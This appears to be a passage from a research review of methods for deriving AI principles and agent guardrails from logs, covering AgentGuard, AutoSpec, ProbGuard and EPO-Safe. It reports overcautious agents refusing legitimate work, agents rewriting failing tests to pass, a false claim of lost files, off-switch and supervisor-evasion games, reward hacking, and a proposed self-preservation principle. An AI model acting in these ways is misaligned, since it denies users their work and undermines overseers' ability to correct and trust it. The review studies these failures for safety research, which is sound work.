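When people write the principles, the model's blind spots no longer affect which ones are included, but people have blind spots too. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a model. He, Nadeem and colleagues report that the participants submitted over 1,100 statements, including one that an AI must protect its existence at all costs and some that contradicted each other. The developers had to filter the proposals and reword the popular ones for training. Some of the principles in use were still too vague to guide anyone, such as a preference for the "most acceptable" response, which leaves the model to decide almost entirely for itself what is acceptable.

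Principles that match people's choices well may also be harder to train a model to follow. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 185 principles by having a language model use each one to choose between pairs of answers. The model's choices were closer to people's when the principle was positive, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, than when it was negative, such as choosing the "least unreliable". Yet models trained on a constitution followed the negative principles well and struggled with the positive ones. A developer who picked principles by the first test alone would have chosen the ones the trained model was less likely to follow.

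## Guardrails for AI agents learned from their own logs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to run commands, edit files or control a household robot. Its log, or trace, records each instruction, what the model wrote, each action it took and the result, such as an error message or a changed file. The log is a better guide to the agent's faults than the agent's description of itself.

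A guardrail checks actions while the agent works and blocks or flags bad ones before they take effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer. If the recipient isn't a verified family member, the agent has to pause and ask the user to confirm. Other rules stop the agent or make it reconsider.

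Experts can write these rules by hand, but agents' models and tools change quickly, so several groups now derive the rules from logs. However, logs don't show which actions were acceptable. One option is to use the agent's usual behaviour as the standard. *TraceAegis* (2025) condenses an agent's recorded runs into rules for its expected behaviour, then looks for departures from them. If the agent had regularly emailed customer records to an outside address in those runs, the emails would count as expected. Four other systems use sources outside the log to judge which actions are acceptable.

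### Failures that people have reviewed

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) learns guardrails for coding agents from failures alone. The failures come from an earlier study, *ABTest*, in which Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) collected 400 user-reported failures, including one where an agent tried to organise some files and then wrongly announced that it had lost them. They turned the reports into 647 test tasks and ran three coding agents on them. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 suspicious behaviours, but people confirmed only 642. Rules learned from every flag would probably have forbidden a lot of harmless behaviour.

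Each of the 642 traces has one action that reviewers marked as wrong. AgentGuard turns that action into a rule stating when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and the stage of work it covers. Suppose an agent asked to fix a bug changes a failing test so that it passes. The resulting rule forbids this unless the task asks for a corrected test, and requires the agent to fix the code instead. Many of the test generators discussed earlier routinely make the forbidden change. Because the rule depends on the reviewers' mark, it would be the same even if agents did this in every task.

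AgentGuard merged 461 such findings into 15 guardrails. Dai and Wang then ran Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 other tasks, three times with the guardrails and three times without. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, the guarded agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which the unguarded agent never did. The guardrails are only instructions in the prompt, so the agent can still break them. Three people judged all the runs and could tell which ones had guardrails, which may have influenced their judgments.

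The 100 tasks were new to AgentGuard, but the failures they caused were mostly of familiar types. The tasks came from the same collection, involved the same code project, and had each already made some agent fail. Dai and Wang didn't test the guardrails on a type of failure missing from the logs.

### Repairing an expert's rule

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, start with rules that experts have written in the AgentSpec language, and correct them using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules combine yes-or-no tests, such as whether a script contacts an outside computer. In the paper's running example, the first rule is very broad:

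flag if (network call)

This rule raises a false alarm when a harmless script fetches information about a software package. AutoSpec uses a program that learns logical rules to find tests that separate the wrongly flagged traces from the unsafe ones. Here the useful test is whether the script uses a package manager, so AutoSpec adds an exception:

flag if (network call and not package manager)

The rule also misses a script that steals login credentials. This script reaches the network through a separate process, so the network test doesn't detect it. The learning program finds that the script reads credentials and contacts an outside computer, and AutoSpec adds a second branch:

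flag if (network call and not package manager) or (reads credentials and contacts outside computer)

AutoSpec tests every proposed edit on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one only if it improves the overall score. It then looks for the remaining mistakes and repeats the process.

The rules are scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe traces caught, and has a maximum of 1. When Ma and colleagues learned rules from 70% of the traces and tested them on the other 30%, the rules scored 0.96 for coding agents and 0.84 for simulated household robots. The paper's headline figures are 0.98 and 0.93, but these equal the scores on the traces used for learning, and the household figure covers all 52 unsafe traces in the collection. The repair was still worthwhile, because the experts' household rules had missed 35 of those 52.

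A random split like this tests the rules on new traces but on few, if any, new kinds of harm. The safe coding examples also make the evaluation easier than real use, because a language model wrote them with instructions to avoid triggering the security tests, and the rules are made of such tests.

### Predicting a danger that experts have defined

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses logs to predict whether an agent will reach an unsafe state, as defined beforehand by experts. In the paper's example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each moment in the log to a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often each combination follows another. It uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state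 depends only on the current one.

Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. According to the logs, at each step it has a 60% chance of returning to turn the stove off, a 30% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of exceeding the time limit. The chance that it eventually exceeds the limit is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 14%

The robot therefore has an 86% chance of staying safe. If its owner has set a minimum of 90%, ProbGuard stops the robot or adds a warning to its prompt.

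ProbGuard uses the robot's logs only to predict its behavior, and the experts set the standard for judging that behavior. A robot that often forgets the stove will therefore set off more alarms, whereas the tolerant miner in the warehouse example raised no alarms for a fault once it became common enough.

In simulated household tasks, the agent ended up in an unsafe state 40.6% of the time without ProbGuard. ProbGuard's warnings reduced this to 14.1%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. When ProbGuard stopped the agent instead, the strictest setting left 2.6% of runs unsafe, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. On a self-driving system, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives when the required safety probability was 30%. At 50%, the false alarm rate was 75%, and at 70% it was 100%.

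The researchers built a separate model for each task or driving scenario from 30 runs, and they report no tests on dangers that the experts hadn't defined. The driving models assign zero probability to any step missing from those runs, so they can't predict a route into danger that includes such a step.

### A model that writes its own rules from one bit

Experts who can define an unsafe state in advance have already done much of the work. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, asks for less. After each attempt, the model learns which of its actions were dangerous, but not why or how dangerous they were. The method, EPO-Safe, works in rounds:

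1. The model reads a description of the task and its current rules, then plans a complete sequence of actions. Its only rule at first is to reach the target efficiently.
2. A simulator carries out the plan, and a detector returns 1 for each dangerous step and 0 for every other step.
3. After a few attempts, the model compares its plans, rewards and warnings, guesses what caused the warnings, and writes a new list of up to ten rules.
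4. The next round starts with the new list. The rules are the model's only memory, because training never changes the model itself.

Gallego tried this on five small grid games, with three rounds of three attempts. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden score that represents what the designer wanted. In one game, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight down is quickest and earns 45 visible points, but the box gets stuck in a corner, which reduces the hidden score to 35. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways and earns 43 on both measures. After one round with warnings, the model wrote that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous and entering it from the west was safe.

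The other games involve a button that disables an off switch, a tile that carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present, a race that the agent should run clockwise, and a bonus item that makes most later moves random. The table gives the median hidden score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the final round:

| Game | Safe route | Rewrites rules, with warnings | Rewrites rules, without warnings | Never rewrites rules |
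|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 43 | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off switch | 42 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Supervisor | 41 | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Race | 20 | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Bonus item | 44 | 44 | 44 | −4 |

With warnings, the model matched the safe route in four of the five games. Its score in the supervisor game is 41 in the paper's text but 25 in the detailed results. Gemini 3 Flash reached 41 in that game but only 14 in the off-switch game. In five text versions of the games, with tasks such as migrating a database, both models finished without triggering any warnings. In the three games where Gallego compared them, one bit per attempt worked about as well as one bit per step.

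### What happened without the danger signal

Gallego concludes that a model that reflects on reward alone becomes less safe. The box game gives some support, because the model wrote a rule against ever moving away from the goal, which excluded the safe detour. In the race, the model began in the right direction, but after it rewrote its rules twice, its hidden score had fallen from 20 to −10. Gallego calls this reward hacking. However, the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model seems to have made a mistake rather than exploited the reward. In the bonus game, reflecting on the reward was enough to find the safe route. The results show that reward alone is unreliable, but not that reflecting on it usually does harm.

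After every attempt in the comparison, the model's prompt included a statement that there had been no safety warnings, even when the model had done something dangerous. This false reassurance is worse than no information about safety, so the experiment is a poor test of learning from reward alone. It is still useful for studying what happens when a detector misses everything.

### Is judging an action easier than writing the rule?

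Gallego derives the danger signal from the hidden score. This could be criticized as circular, since anyone who knows enough to build the detector could apparently write the rules directly. Gallego replies that judging one action is a much narrower task than writing a rule. For example, a person might see that pushing the box caused a problem without being able to explain that the direction of the push mattered.

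This reply has considerable merit. A bystander in the warehouse could press a button whenever the robot passed uncomfortably fast, even if they couldn't name a speed limit. If they pressed it at 1.1 and 1.3 m/s but not at 0.7 or 0.9, a model could infer a limit of about 1.0 m/s. This method would still work if the robot sped in 300 of 1,000 passes, because the bystander would press the button each of those 300 times.

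The games don't test the reply very well, though. In the off-switch game, the detector gives a warning when the agent steps on the button, and the model learns to avoid it. Whoever programmed that detector had already written the rule. The same is true of the bonus item. The box game is a better test because the model had to work out which direction was dangerous.

The reply fails if the signal misses some kind of harm. If the supervisor were the detector and could report only what happened while present, the model might infer that the forbidden tile is dangerous when the supervisor is there and safe otherwise. Its rules would then permit the misbehaviour that the game was designed to expose.

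Gallego tested only the opposite error, false warnings. When the detector flagged half of all safe steps, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, but in the supervisor game it fell from 41 to 17. Gallego expects missed warnings to do more damage, and the results for the model that was told "no safety warnings" after every attempt suggest that this is right.

Some harms are also hard to recognise from a single action. Ma and colleagues point out that reading credentials and contacting an outside service can each be harmless, but doing one after the other may be theft. Similarly, a robot does no immediate harm by leaving the kitchen with the stove on. A reviewer who judged each step separately might approve all of them.

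A perfect detector doesn't help with dangers that the agent never encounters. In the race, Claude usually started in the right direction and received no warnings, so it had no reason to write a rule against going the other way. In one run with a single bit per attempt, it turned the wrong way in the second round, triggered 45 dangerous steps, and recovered in the third. Such mistakes are harmless in a game, but the warning comes only after the action, and in the database task the dangerous action permanently destroys data.

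An agent could learn its rules in a simulation first, but those rules would cover only the dangers in the simulation. Gallego tested the rules in the same games that produced them, and acknowledges that they cover only failures the agent has experienced.

### How well people judge single actions

Gallego suggests that human reviewers could supply the danger signal. Ma and colleagues suggest using users' responses when an agent asks for permission, both approvals and rejections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

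The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. Even so, 13.6% is far too low for approvals to be reliable labels.

Such labels could even damage a good guardrail. Suppose a rule correctly blocks 100 dangerous commands, 86 of which users would have approved. AutoSpec would count those 86 as false alarms and look for an exception to let them through.

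EPO-Safe would have trouble too. If an agent takes the same dangerous action in all three attempts of a round, and a reviewer independently catches it 13.6% of the time, the chance of at least one warning is about 36%, and the chance of two or more is only 5%. In Gallego's tests with false warnings, one of the model's rules was to ignore a warning unless it appeared in at least two attempts. That is a sensible filter for false alarms, but here it would discard most of the real warnings.

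Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, so its verdicts might make better labels, although a learned judge can miss the same problems as the agent. People also judge better when they have more information. After AgentGuard's runs, the three reviewers examined the commands, changed files and results, and agreed closely before discussing their verdicts (κ = 0.87). Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of single permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. A developer would probably learn more from a few complete runs that people have reviewed carefully than from thousands of quick approvals.
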